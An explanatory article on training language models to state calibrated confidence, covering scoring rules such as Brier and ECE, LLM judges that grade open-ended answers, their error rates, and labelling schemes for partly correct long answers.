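# Using a judge model to grade open-ended answers and label a model's confidence

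## Confidence labels and why open-ended answers need a grader

A large language model writes text one small piece, called a token, at a time. It will answer almost any question, and its wrong answers often sound as sure as its right ones. Researchers have therefore tried to get models to say how likely each answer is to be right, as in "New York City, 80%". This probability, whether given in words or figures, is the model's *stated confidence*. If these probabilities are reliable, a reader can act on a 95% answer and check a 40% one.

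Without further training, the confidence that models state in their answers is mostly not trustworthy. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, drew ten answers to each question in a mathematics training set from each of three models. Fewer than 5% of the answers had a stated confidence below 0.5, and the wrong answers had the same few high values as the right ones. Training can correct much of this, but it needs a target, the *confidence label*, which has to come from something that can tell whether the answer was right.

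Suppose a model is asked which city hosted the 1964 World's Fair, and it answers "NYC" with a stated confidence of 0.9. Nobody can look up the true probability that this model gets this question right, so we can't check 0.9 directly. But a person can check whether "NYC" is right and grade the answer 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. That grade is enough to train on, because a 1 raises the model's stated confidence and a 0 lowers it. If the grade is wrong, training moves the confidence in the wrong direction.

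### Calibration, ranking and how to score them

We need many answers to tell whether a model's 0.9 confidence labels are accurate. *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) uses the standard definition, under which a model is calibrated if a proportion p of the answers it gives probability p are correct. For example, nine in ten of the answers it labels 0.9 should be correct.

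Calibration is different from ranking, which is only about whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect separation.

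Five answers are enough to see the measures disagree.

| Answer | Stated confidence | Grade | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ("NYC") | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 |

The *Brier score* is the average of the last column. With c for stated confidence, y for the grade and N for the number of answers:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (c − y)²

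Here it is 1.35 / 5 = 0.27, and lower is better. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) works on groups of answers with similar confidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), which took ECE as its main measure, cuts the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals, finds the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each, and weights each gap by the group's share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (group size / N) × |accuracy of group − average confidence of group|

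Two of the three answers at 0.9 are right, a gap of 0.233 between confidence and accuracy. One of the two answers at 0.4 is right, a gap of 0.1. So ECE is 0.6 × 0.233 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.18. The AUROC, over the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, is 0.58.

Suppose a second model states 0.6 for every answer. Three of the five answers are right, so its ECE is exactly zero. Its Brier score is 0.24, better than the 0.27 above. But its AUROC is 0.5, and its confidence labels don't help a reader choose which answer to look up. Wang and colleagues give this as their reason for reporting AUROC next to ECE. Lin and colleagues note that the Brier score, which they call mean squared error, mixes calibration with sharpness, roughly how far the numbers separate one answer from another. Both affect the score. Restating the first model's 0.9s as 0.67 and its 0.4s as 0.5 also brings its ECE to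 zero, keeps the ranking of its answers, and lowers its Brier score to 0.233, below the second model's 0.24.

Real systems also show this split between ranking and calibration. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) tested several ways of getting a confidence from one model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from more than one paragraph. The average probability the model gave to the tokens of its own answer ranked answers well (AUROC 0.72) but was badly calibrated (ECE 0.36). A linear classifier on the model's internal state was better calibrated (ECE 0.10) but barely separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.55).

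### Why squared error pulls towards the average label

A *scoring rule* turns a stated probability and an outcome into a penalty. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 wanted a score that forecasters could not game by being dishonest. A rule is *proper* if forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the probability they actually believe. It is *strictly proper* if every other report has a higher expected penalty. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, state this condition as the uniqueness of the best score.

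That the Brier score qualifies takes two lines. Let Y be the label, m its average, and c the stated confidence:

E[(c − Y)²] = E[(c − m)² + 2(c − m)(m − Y) + (m − Y)²]

= (c − m)² + E[(m − Y)²]

The middle term drops out because m − Y averages to zero, and the last term does not depend on c. The expected loss is therefore lowest at c = m and rises with the square of the distance from it. If a certain kind of answer is right 70% of the time, the average loss is 0.21 for a stated confidence of 0.7, 0.25 for 0.9, and 0.30 for 1.0.

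The same argument works when Y is not 0 or 1, for example when a partly right answer gets a label of 0.6. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) gives the general result that expected squared error is lowest at the mean. The choice of squared error matters because expected absolute error is lowest at the median. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the median outcome is "right", so a model that minimised the expected value of |c − Y| would state 100% confidence.

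The average m is taken over cases that the model cannot tell apart, so if the model can separate easy questions from hard ones, the loss is lowest when its confidence for each group equals that group's average. m is also an average of labels, which may be wrong. When a judge supplies them, the loss is lowest when the model's confidence equals the rate at which the judge passes such answers, which can be higher or lower than the rate at which the answers are correct.

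### How a label enters training

In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer fixes the answers and labels in advance, and the model learns to reproduce the label when it sees the question and answer. Lin and colleagues were the first to do this for confidence stated in words, using GPT-3 on arithmetic. They collected the model's own answers to about 10,000 problems, 100 from each narrow type, and labeled every answer with the model's accuracy on that type. A model that got 30% of a type right would learn to say 30% for every answer of that type. They conceded that this could give "10 × 10 = 100" a low label, since GPT-3 found most two-digit multiplication hard. On a test set of a different kind of question, with several right answers, the trained model's Brier score was 22.0 on a scale of 100 (lower is better), compared with 37.4 for the probabilities the untrained model gave its answers. They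 called the method less principled than reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule, and chose it partly because it was easier to run through OpenAI's API.

Later work labels each answer with its own grade. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *ConfTuner* that a group's accuracy is a fair label only if its questions are equivalent. The model states its confidence as text, such as the token "80", not as a direct numerical output. They therefore take the probability the model gives to each figure from 0 to 100, multiply it by that figure's squared error, and add up the results. The sum is lowest when all the probability is on the figure nearest the true chance of being right. After training on HotpotQA with right-or-wrong labels, Llama-3.1-8B's ECE on that dataset fell from 0.48 to 0.04.

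*Soft labels* lie between the two, using probabilities in place of a plain 0 or 1. Wang and colleagues sample 50 answers per question and label each one halfway between its own grade and the question's success rate. If 60% of the answers are right, right answers get 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3, so the labels average 0.6, matching the success rate. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) describes a variant in which right answers get the success rate and wrong ones get zero. On the same question, those labels average 0.36. They teach a model to be less confident in a lucky success than in a routine one, but under a Brier loss, a model that could not tell its right answers from its wrong ones would settle on 0.36 and be underconfident.

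In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers during training, and each answer's grade is used to compute a reward. Damani and colleagues use the grade minus the squared gap between grade and stated confidence. If an answer has chance p of being right and the model honestly states confidence p, the expected reward is p², so the model still gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same formula by averaging over users with every level of tolerance for error. Some proper scoring rules would not preserve this incentive. With the logarithmic score in place of the squared gap, an honest fifty-fifty answer gets an expected reward of about −0.19, while a surely wrong answer with a confidence of zero gets 0, so the model would do better by being wrong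 on purpose. On HotpotQA, the Damani reward cut ECE to 0.03, compared with 0.37 for ordinary reward for right answers, at nearly the same accuracy (62.1% against 63.0%).

According to *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), reinforcement learning lowers the probability of confident errors most and strengthens confident right answers, but its weakness is that it only redistributes probability among answers the model could already write. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues found that a model that almost never writes a low confidence number gets little chance to learn when to use one. A supervised training set needs grading only once, and a person can check a sample before training starts. In reinforcement learning, the grader works throughout training, on answers that no person has seen and that change as the model changes.

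### From string matching to a judge

Multiple-choice answers are trivial to grade because a program only has to compare the model's letter with the answer key. Math problems with a single final number are nearly as easy. Damani and colleagues could also use exact string matching on HotpotQA, where the answers are short.

String matching can mark correct open-ended answers wrong. For example, "NYC" and "New York City" name the same place but share no word. If we used string matching to grade the table above, answer 1 would get a 0, the Brier score would rise from 0.27 to 0.43, and the ECE would rise from 0.18 to 0.38, with no change in what the model wrote. In training, a correct answer with a confidence of 0.9 would get a label of 0.

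Longer lists of acceptable answers help a little. *What's in a Name?* (2021) strips trivial formatting differences and then adds every alias found in a large database, so that "Sun Life Stadium" also accepts "Joe Robbie Stadium" and "Land Shark Stadium". But lists of names cannot cover answers written as sentences. *CFMatch* (2024) gives an example in which the reference answer is "Selina D'Arcy" and the model answers "Elizabeth Hartman played the role of Selina D'Arcy". Two annotators reviewed 250 answers on which automatic matchers had disagreed. They judged that 90% were correct answers that exact match had marked wrong, and that about half were correct answers with extra information. Because the sample contained only hard cases, the 90% figure does not estimate how often string matching fails in general.

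*Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) sorted the failures of exact matching by cause. In 50.3% of them, the answer meant the same as the reference answer but used different words. Questions that ask for a list accounted for 20.6%, and answers more or less specific than the reference for 15.0%. Another 14% came from ambiguous questions or wrong reference answers in the dataset.

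The common remedy is a *judge*, a language model prompted or trained to grade another model's answer. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, used one to avoid marking too many correct answers wrong. They gave the judge the question, the model's answer and a *reference answer*, a known acceptable answer, and asked whether the two answers were semantically equivalent, yes or no. They used GPT-3.5 as the judge for two datasets but switched to GPT-4 for the third, a trivia set, because GPT-3.5 disagreed too often with a human evaluator there, even though the answers were short. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) describes the general form, in which the judge may also see supporting documents and may return a graded score.

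Grading is harder without a reference answer because the judge must decide whether the answer is true, using its own knowledge or documents, instead of comparing it with the reference. If the judge lacks the knowledge, its grade is a guess. Trainers often have no alternative because many open-ended questions have no answer key. Even when a reference exists, it may be wrong or may be only one of several good answers.

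### The two ways a judge can be wrong

A judge's *false pass rate*, a, is the share of wrong answers that it marks right, and its *false fail rate*, b, is the share of right answers that it marks wrong. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, write a as one minus the judge's specificity and b as one minus its sensitivity, terms from medical diagnostic testing. Estimating either rate requires a *gold set*, answers that careful people have graded. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates the false positive rate, a, and the true positive rate, 1 − b, by counting on a small gold set.

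In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge model and human raters both graded GPT-4o's answers to questions about statutes, with the official answer at hand. They agreed on 88.3% of the answers, marking 61.2% right and 27.1% wrong. The judge alone passed 0.9%, and the humans alone passed 10.8%. The judge therefore passed about 3% of the 28.0% of answers that humans marked wrong (a), and failed 15% of the 72.0% that humans marked right (b). It tended to fail answers that were consistent with the facts but underspecified. By its grades GPT-4o was right 62.1% of the time, compared with 72.0% by the human grades.

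## Grading short answers as right or wrong

To label a model's confidence on short answers, a trainer collects questions with reference answers, has the model answer them, writes a grading prompt, reads the judge's verdicts, attaches them to the answers as labels, and trains on the labeled answers. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) followed these steps with about 20,000 answers in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, and later studies copied much of their method. Several steps that look clerical can change which answers are labeled correct.

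### Collecting questions and answers

The training questions came from 16 public datasets covering science, common sense, reading and mathematics. For testing, Kapoor and colleagues used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. They hid the options, had the model write its own answer, and used the text of the correct option as the reference.

Hiding the options of multiple-choice questions is an easy way to get open-ended questions with an answer key, but some questions make little sense without their options. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability*, used this method too, but kept a harder version of MMLU in multiple-choice form for that reason. Hiding the options can also leave a question with several good answers but only one reference. In their tests, Llama-3.1-8B got 64% of MMLU right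 with the options and 30% without them. Much of that drop must come from losing the chance to guess or recognise the answer. A judge that grades every answer against a single reference would add to the drop, but these figures don't show by how much.

Kapoor and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always takes its most probable next token, so they collected one fixed answer per question. Wang and colleagues sampled 50 answers per question. Sampling many answers shows the model both right and wrong answers to the same question, but the cost of grading rises in proportion.

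Khanmohammadi and colleagues told the model to state its answer directly and cut off its output at 30 tokens. Short, bare answers are easier to grade, but a model trained only on them may not carry its confidence over to the longer replies it gives users.

### Writing the grading prompt

Kapoor and colleagues gave the judge the question, the correct answer and the model's answer, which they presented as a student's work. They told the judge that the answer must be "correct and specific but not overcomplete", that giving two different answers counts as wrong, and that small formatting differences don't matter. The judge had to reply yes or no without explanation.

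They used a judge because string matching fails correct answers that are worded differently from the reference and can pass wrong ones. For example, if the question asks for the word for moving quickly on foot and the reference is "run", string matching passes "a bank run".

Take the World's Fair question again, with "New York City" as the reference, and apply the prompt's rules to three answers.

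| Model's answer | Does it contain the reference text? | Verdict under the prompt | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "NYC, on the same site as the 1939 fair" | No | Yes | 1 |
| "Somewhere in New York State" | No | No | 0 |
| "Seattle, or possibly New York City" | Yes | No | 0 |

String matching would mislabel the top and bottom answers. If the model had stated 90% confidence in each answer, training would barely change its confidence in the top one and sharply lower its confidence in the other two.

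The middle answer is true but too vague for a question that asks for a city. If it were shortened to "New York", the prompt would not settle whether to accept it, because the word "specific" does not define how much detail is needed. A strict reading makes sense when a vague answer is useless, such as a drug dose without a unit. A lenient reading makes sense when the reference has more detail than the question asks for, such as a full date when the question asks only for the year. A reasonable rule is to require the detail that the question asks for, whatever the reference contains. Without such a rule, the judge will apply its own standard, and the labels will depend on it.

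The top answer has the opposite problem, because it adds a true remark about 1939 that the reference doesn't mention. The judge has to ignore the remark or check it from its own knowledge. A judge could also take "not overcomplete" as a reason to fail the answer, although the prompt's example is about giving two different answers.

If the remark were false, whether the answer should pass would depend on what the stated confidence is meant to cover. If readers will take "90%" to cover the whole sentence, a false remark should lower the label. If it covers only the city, the prompt should tell the judge to grade only the city. Answers with many such details need partial credit.

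Khanmohammadi and colleagues (2025) rewrote the prompt to focus on meaning. They told the judge to reject responses that were ambiguous or gave conflicting or multiple answers, and to ignore differences in spelling, synonyms and phrasing. These instructions are clearer than "overcomplete", but they still don't cover extra detail.

Both prompts forbid an explanation. A one-word verdict uses few tokens and is easy to parse, and grading names and dates takes little reasoning. An explanation lets the judge convert units or recognize that 0.75 equals 3/4, but it uses many more tokens and makes the reply longer to parse. The simplest way to choose is to grade the same few hundred human-graded answers both ways and compare the errors.

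### From verdict to label

A judge's yes is usually converted to 1 and its no to 0, but refusals don't fit either label well. "I don't know" is not equivalent to any reference answer, so under either prompt the judge should output no, and the refusal gets a 0. This is fair for measuring accuracy but less suitable for confidence, because a refusal makes no claim that could be right. Training on many refusals also teaches the model to associate the words "I don't know" with low confidence, which would raise AUROC without improving the confidence estimates for real answers. It seems better to leave refusals out of confidence training and report how many there were.

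Broken outputs are different because the model tried to answer and failed. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi et al., 2026) graded 347,496 solutions from six models that write out their reasoning. It excluded about 6.5% of outputs, mainly those that were empty or stuck in a loop.

The exclusions removed 14.5% of test answers for the smallest model, Phi-4-mini, and 2.2% for QwQ-32B. Phi-4-mini was right on 53% of its remaining answers, or 45% if the excluded ones count as wrong. Excluding them is defensible when the aim is to compare ways of estimating confidence on finished answers, but someone using the model would encounter those failures.

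The judge may also reply with something other than yes or no, such as "partially". Scoring these replies as 0 takes no extra work, but it raises the false fail rate. For example, if 30 of 1,000 verdicts are unreadable and they include 20 of the 600 right answers, the rate rises by 3.3 percentage points. Dropping the unreadable verdicts avoids this, but it probably removes the borderline answers, where a judge is most likely to hedge. Asking the judge again takes little compute. Comparing the probabilities that the judge gives to "yes" and "no" as its next token always produces a verdict.

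### Choosing the judge

Kapoor and colleagues tested three graders on one model's answers to questions from five MMLU subjects. They measured how far each grader's estimate of the model's accuracy was from an estimate based on human grades, which some of the authors supplied.

| Subject | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | String matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 1.0% | 5.4% | 13.8% |
| Anatomy | 1.5% | 14.8% | 13.3% |
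| World religions | 1.8% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Mathematics | 3.7% | 14.8% | 12.4% |
| Philosophy | 14.5% | 2.3% | 22.8% |
| Average | 4.5% | 8.7% | 16.8% |

They chose GPT-3.5 Turbo to save time and money, although GPT-4 was closer on average. The results varied by subject. GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse than string matching in anatomy and mathematics, and more than half of GPT-4's total error came from philosophy.

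These figures are also gaps in overall accuracy, which can hide disagreements between the judge and the humans on individual answers. If a judge passes ten wrong answers and fails ten right ones, the gap is zero but twenty labels are wrong. The share of wrong labels is therefore at least as large as the gap. In anatomy, at least 14.8% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's labels differed from the human ones, and the true figure could be much higher. A trainer needs to know the share of wrong labels because each confidence label belongs to a single answer, and estimating that share properly takes a gold set.

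Later studies have relied heavily on this small check. The 2025 study used GPT-4o-mini as its judge and the 2026 benchmark used GPT-5-nano. Both cited the 4.5% figure as support, though it was measured with GPT-4 grading short answers from one older model. The newer judges may well be better, but the figure doesn't show that. Small judges are attractive because they are cheap. Labelling everything in the benchmark cost about $746, or a fifth of a cent per solution.

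### Training a probability of being right

Kapoor and colleagues showed the model a question and its answer and asked whether the answer was correct, with two options, "i" for no and "ii" for yes. The judge's verdict determined which option the model was trained to choose. The confidence is the probability the model gives to "ii" divided by the total probability it gives to the two options. The model was not trained to state this number, so users see it only if a program reads it from the model and displays it.

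Training the choice this way uses the logarithmic score, which is also proper, so the model still does best by matching the judge's pass rate.

They tested this on six models: LLaMA-2 7B and 13B, Mistral 7B, and the chat version of each. They used LoRA, which keeps the original weights and trains small added matrices, and they penalised the model for drifting from its original predictions. In the ablation, they call this a KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. But according to the appendix, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative, because neither direction of KL worked well enough. Averaged over the six models, the penalty cut ECE from 29.9% to 10.8% but raised AUROC only from 70.2% to 71.6%, so it improved calibration much more than ranking.

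They held out 2,000 of the graded answers for *temperature scaling*, which divides the model's raw scores for the two options by a single number T, chosen to fit those answers. With T = 2, a confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.81. The answers stay in the same order of confidence, so AUROC does not change. But when the judge supplies the held-out grades, T is fitted to the judge's pass rate, including its mistakes.

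On open-ended MMLU, the trained models beat every method that worked without labels. A model's stated confidence ranked answers fairly well but was badly calibrated, even after temperature scaling. Agreement among ten sampled answers could be well calibrated but ranked answers poorly. A small classifier on the frozen model's internal state did well on multiple choice but fell behind on open-ended questions, where good results required changing the model's own features. GPT-3.5 Turbo also graded the test answers, so these results measure agreement with its grades.

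To test what the models had learned, Kapoor and colleagues kept the labels but replaced the model's answers in the training data with wrong ones, so that only the question could predict the label. The estimates were about as good as the frozen classifier's and clearly worse than those from normal training. The normally trained model had therefore learned something about which questions are hard and something about whether a particular answer fits.

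Another test used automatic test cases instead of a judge to grade the programs that models wrote for 62 easy coding problems. Training improved AUROC for all three models, for example from 66% to 85% for Mistral 7B. Mistral 7B's ECE fell from 70% to 21%, but the other two models' ECE rose slightly. The evidence is limited, since LLaMA-2 7B solved only two of the problems, but it suggests that ranking carries over to new kinds of task more easily than calibration does.

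Kapoor and colleagues found that about 1,000 graded answers were almost as good as 20,000, and the gains shrank after about 5,000. They chose the cheaper judge so they could grade more answers. If 1,000 labels are nearly enough, it may be wiser to pay for a stronger judge, or for people to grade the whole set.

### Training a spoken number

A reader of a chat reply needs the number in the text. Li and colleagues train this directly in ConfTuner, with a label that is still only 0 or 1. Their prompt asks for an answer of one or two sentences followed by a confidence. The loss is the one described earlier, which weights each figure's squared error by the model's probability for that figure. With qᵢ for the probability of the figure i, rescaled so that the probabilities of all the figures from 0 to 100 add up to one, and y for the label, it is:

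Loss = Σ qᵢ × (y − i/100)²

This is called the tokenized Brier score. Suppose the model puts all its probability on three numbers, and answers of this kind are right 60% of the time.

| Figure | Model's probability | Squared error if right | Squared error if wrong | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| 60 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
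| Loss | | 0.103 | 0.643 | 0.319 |

A label of 0 gives a loss of 0.643, most of it from the figure 90, so training moves probability away from 90 and towards 20. A label of 1 moves probability the other way, but by less. Over many answers, the expected loss is the average of the last column, weighted by the model's probabilities. A weighted average can't be lower than its lowest entry, so the model minimises the loss by putting all its probability on 60. This is the core of Li and colleagues' proof. The labels are only ones and zeros, and the figure of 60 comes from the mix of the two.

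The proof describes the lowest point of the loss, which training may not come close to reaching. On HotpotQA, ECE fell from 0.68 to 0.10 for Ministral-8B but only from 0.63 to 0.42 for Qwen2.5-7B. Training also sometimes made Llama leave out its confidence or repeat itself, until Li and colleagues added a term that rewards ordinary text, much like Kapoor and colleagues' penalty for drift. Llama's average ECE over five datasets was 0.18 when it had to state its confidence before its answer, compared with 0.11 when the answer came first.

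ConfTuner needed only 2,000 training answers, one per question. As Li and colleagues say, the method needs no ground-truth confidence scores, but it does need each answer labeled right or wrong. GPT-4o labeled the answers for the training set, HotpotQA. Damani and colleagues could use string matching on the same dataset, but Li and colleagues asked for answers in sentences and so needed a judge.

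GPT-4o also graded the HotpotQA and TruthfulQA tests. On the other three test sets, the model extracted its final answer and Li and colleagues compared it with the reference. On one of these, TriviaQA, Llama's ECE fell from 0.19 to 0.04. This is reassuring because a model that had only learned GPT-4o's grading habits would be unlikely to do so well there.

### Grading the steps of a solution

Reasoning models often write thousands of words before a short final answer. The Khanmohammadi benchmark of 2026 has labels for parts of this text. A program splits each solution into chunks at phrases that signal a change of direction, such as "wait", "alternatively" or "let me double-check". GPT-5-nano then marks each chunk 1 if its intermediate result matches the final reference answer, 0 if it doesn't, and null if the chunk contains no result. It also grades the final answer separately.

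These marks record whether the solution has reached the right answer yet, although Khanmohammadi and colleagues describe them as correctness labels for intermediate steps. Suppose a problem asks how many pencils are left when someone has 12 boxes of 8 and gives 20 pencils away, and the reference answer is 76. A chunk that correctly finds 12 × 8 = 96 gets a 0 because 96 isn't 76. The next chunk, which subtracts 20, gets a 1.

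The counts are consistent with this interpretation. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 97% of Qwen3-8B's final answers were right, but only 46% of its chunks matched the reference. Another 19% had a different result, and 35% had no result. Some of that 19% must be mistakes that the model later corrected, but many are probably valid intermediate steps.

Such labels could help a program decide when a model can stop reasoning, but they are poor targets for confidence in a single step and did not help much with confidence in the final answer. One method in the benchmark trains a small classifier on each chunk and uses the score of the first chunk that passes a threshold. Its AUROC was 0.60, no better than the models' own stated confidence, while a text classifier that read the whole solution reached 0.67. ECE was 0.20 for the chunk method, 0.28 for stated confidence and 0.16 for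 the text classifier.

The benchmark's counts also show why it is useful to check the pass rate for each dataset before training. Magistral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, passed on only 14% of the GSM8K problems, while Phi-4-mini, about a sixth of its size, passed on 97%. It is hard to believe that the models' abilities differ that much. Khanmohammadi and colleagues had set a strong penalty on repeated tokens for Magistral-Small to prevent loops, which could cause arithmetic errors, and 63% of its chunks contained no result. The judge may also have missed answers that were there. Whatever the cause, training on those labels would teach Magistral-Small to report low confidence on grade-school math.

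Some of the benchmark's questions don't suit a yes-or-no grade. Its training data includes open questions from law exams, where the reference is a full written answer. Under a strict reading of the prompt, an essay that finds three of the four legal issues gets a 0, the same as one that finds none, because neither matches the reference.

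## Giving partial credit to long answers

An essay that finds three of the four legal issues deserves *graded credit*, a score between 0 and 1 for a partly correct answer. But graded credit makes a model's stated confidence ambiguous. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models* that "70% confident" in a long answer can mean a 70% chance that it is completely right, or certainty that it is 70% right.

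The chance that a long answer is entirely correct can be much lower than the expected share of its claims that are true. Suppose an answer makes eight *claims*, each a single checkable statement, and each claim has a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others. On average, 90% of the claims will be true, but the chance that all eight are true is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. Someone who plans to use the answer without checking it needs the 0.43, while someone who wants to know how much of it they will have to correct needs the 90%.

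The confidence a model learns to report depends on how answers are labeled. Under squared error, a model does best by reporting the average label. Suppose each answer makes eight independent claims, each with a 90% chance of being true. If flawless answers are labeled 1 and all others 0, the model learns to report 0.43. If the label is the share of claims that are true, it learns to report 0.90. If the judge passes answers with at most one false claim, it learns to report 0.81. Each model would be perfectly calibrated against its own labels, but a reader who saw only the number could not tell which kind of label it was based on.

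The 0.43 chance of a flawless answer also depends on the claims being independent. If they are all true or all false together, that chance is 0.90. If no two errors occur in the same answer, it is 0.20. The expected share of true claims is 0.90 in every case, because it is the average of the claims' probabilities, which does not depend on how the claims are related.

There are four common ways to label a long answer. Suppose a model writes, "The 1964 World's Fair opened in Queens in April 1964 under Robert Moses. It drew 90 million visitors, who saw the Unisphere, a steel globe." This makes six claims, and only the attendance figure is wrong (it was about 51 million).

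| Scheme | Label |
|---|---|
| One verdict for the whole answer | 0 |
| A score from 0 to 5, divided by 5 | 0.6 or 0.8, depending on the judge |
| One label per sentence | 1 and 0 |
| One label per claim | 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 (a share of 0.83) |

### One verdict for the whole answer

The strict form of this label is:

y = 1 if every claim in the answer is true, and 0 otherwise

A strict verdict, which fails an answer for any error, makes sense when one mistake ruins the result, as in a program or a list of drug doses. In ordinary prose it becomes less informative as answers get longer. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, had people check biographies from three systems, and those from ChatGPT contained 34.7 facts on average. If each fact had an independent 90% chance of being true, only about 2.5% of such biographies would be flawless. Nearly every label would be 0, and a model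 could get a low loss by stating a confidence near zero every time. A strict verdict would also fail both of two biographies that Min and colleagues show, although one has 66.7% of its facts supported and the other only 10%.

A judge that only says whether a long answer is correct will probably let small errors through, and the trainer won't know how many, or whether the judge is more lenient with longer answers. The model then learns to predict how likely this judge is to pass the answer. Adding a third verdict for partly supported answers doesn't solve the problem, because people may disagree about what counts as partial support, as Min and colleagues note.

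### A score on a scale

A judge can instead grade the answer on a scale. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-4 the question, a reference answer, the model's answer, scoring criteria and some graded examples, and asked for a score from 0 to 5. They told it that the reference was not the only correct response. For question answering, they had it grade each answer three times. With N gradings, the label is:

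y = (1/N) × Σ (score / 5)

Three human annotators scored 75 answers from each of two datasets, for comparison with the judge's scores. ASQA has ambiguous factual questions that need long answers, and ELI5 has Reddit requests for simple explanations. The alternative to the judge was each dataset's usual automatic metric. For ASQA, it checks whether the known short answers appear word for word in the text. For ELI5, it checks how many claims from the reference answer appear.

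| Dataset | Grader | Correlation with humans (100 is perfect) | Average gap from human score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | GPT-4 | 76.2 | 12.9 |
| ASQA | Automatic metric | 47.8 | 43.0 |
| ELI5 | GPT-4 | 71.5 | 9.1 |
| ELI5 | Automatic metric | 42.9 | 52.0 |

GPT-4 was clearly the better grader, but its average gap on ASQA was still more than 10 points, or half a step on the scale.

The score can differ from the share of the answer that is true. Under the ASQA criteria, an answer with about half its facts right gets a 2, which becomes 0.4. The score also drops if the answer misses the point of the question, even if every fact is true. A model trained on these labels learns to predict a rubric score, so users would need to know the rubric to interpret its confidence.

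A finer scale may not give finer labels. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) had a model rate its confidence in individual claims from 0 to 1, and the ratings took only a few distinct values.

Averaging the scores loses information too. An answer that gets 5 from half its graders and 0 from the rest has the same average as one that gets 3 from half and 2 from the rest. Huang and colleagues therefore treat both correctness and confidence as distributions over the possible scores, so the model can express "x% confident that this answer is y% correct". The judge's repeated scores give the correctness distribution. To get the confidence distribution, they had the model either grade its own answer ten times or compare it with other answers it had sampled for the same question.

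Their main measure, ECE-M, calculates calibration error separately for each score. For a score of 4, it compares the probability the model gave to "this answer will get a 4" with how often such answers did get a 4. It then weights each error by how common that score is:

ECE-M = Σ (share of answers with score s) × (ECE for score s)

The weighting can give odd results. Suppose 10% of answers score 2, 20% score 3, 40% score 4 and 30% score 5. A model that is certain every answer will score 4 has an ECE-M of 0.38. A model that is certain every answer will score 0 has a better ECE-M, 0.30, because its largest error is at score 0, which never occurs and so gets no weight. ECE-M also ignores the distance between scores, so it treats predicting 0 the same as predicting 4 when an answer scores 5.

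In the experiments, one baseline used the probability of the answer's text and put most of its confidence on the lowest score. On ASQA, its ECE-M was 28.2%, slightly better than the 29.0% from repeated self-grading, but its confidence had almost no correlation with the grades (0.7 out of 100). Huang and colleagues therefore also report the correlation between expected confidence and expected score. Comparing sampled answers did best on ASQA, with an ECE-M of 18.3% and a correlation of 46.8.

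They also fine-tuned Llama-2-13B to grade itself, using about 1,800 answers with scores and explanations from GPT-4, which agrees fairly well with humans as a judge. This did not teach the model to estimate its own scores. The correlation fell from 18.1 to 13.6, and ECE-M rose from 30.3% to 32.4%. They suggest that the task may be too complex for the light fine-tuning they used.

Ordinary ECE can also handle partial credit. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) replaces each group's accuracy with its average grade. It also asks models for the quantity the grade measures, such as the expected fraction of test cases a program will pass, so that the meaning of the confidence number is clear. But a group with an average grade of 0.7 could contain answers that are all 70% right, or a mix of perfect and worthless ones, and ECE is the same for both. *Improving the Calibration of Confidence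 Scores in Text Generation* (2025) concludes that calibration is well defined for yes-or-no outcomes and that measures for continuous ones need more work.

### One label per sentence

Here the label for sentence j is:

yⱼ = 1 if every claim in sentence j is true, and 0 otherwise

A program can split text into sentences without rewriting anything, and each confidence applies to words the reader can see. But sentences are often too big to grade as a single unit. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. Neither 0 nor 1 is a good label for those mixed sentences. In the World's Fair answer, the second sentence gets a 0 for its attendance figure, so training would also lower the model's confidence in the claim about the Unisphere.

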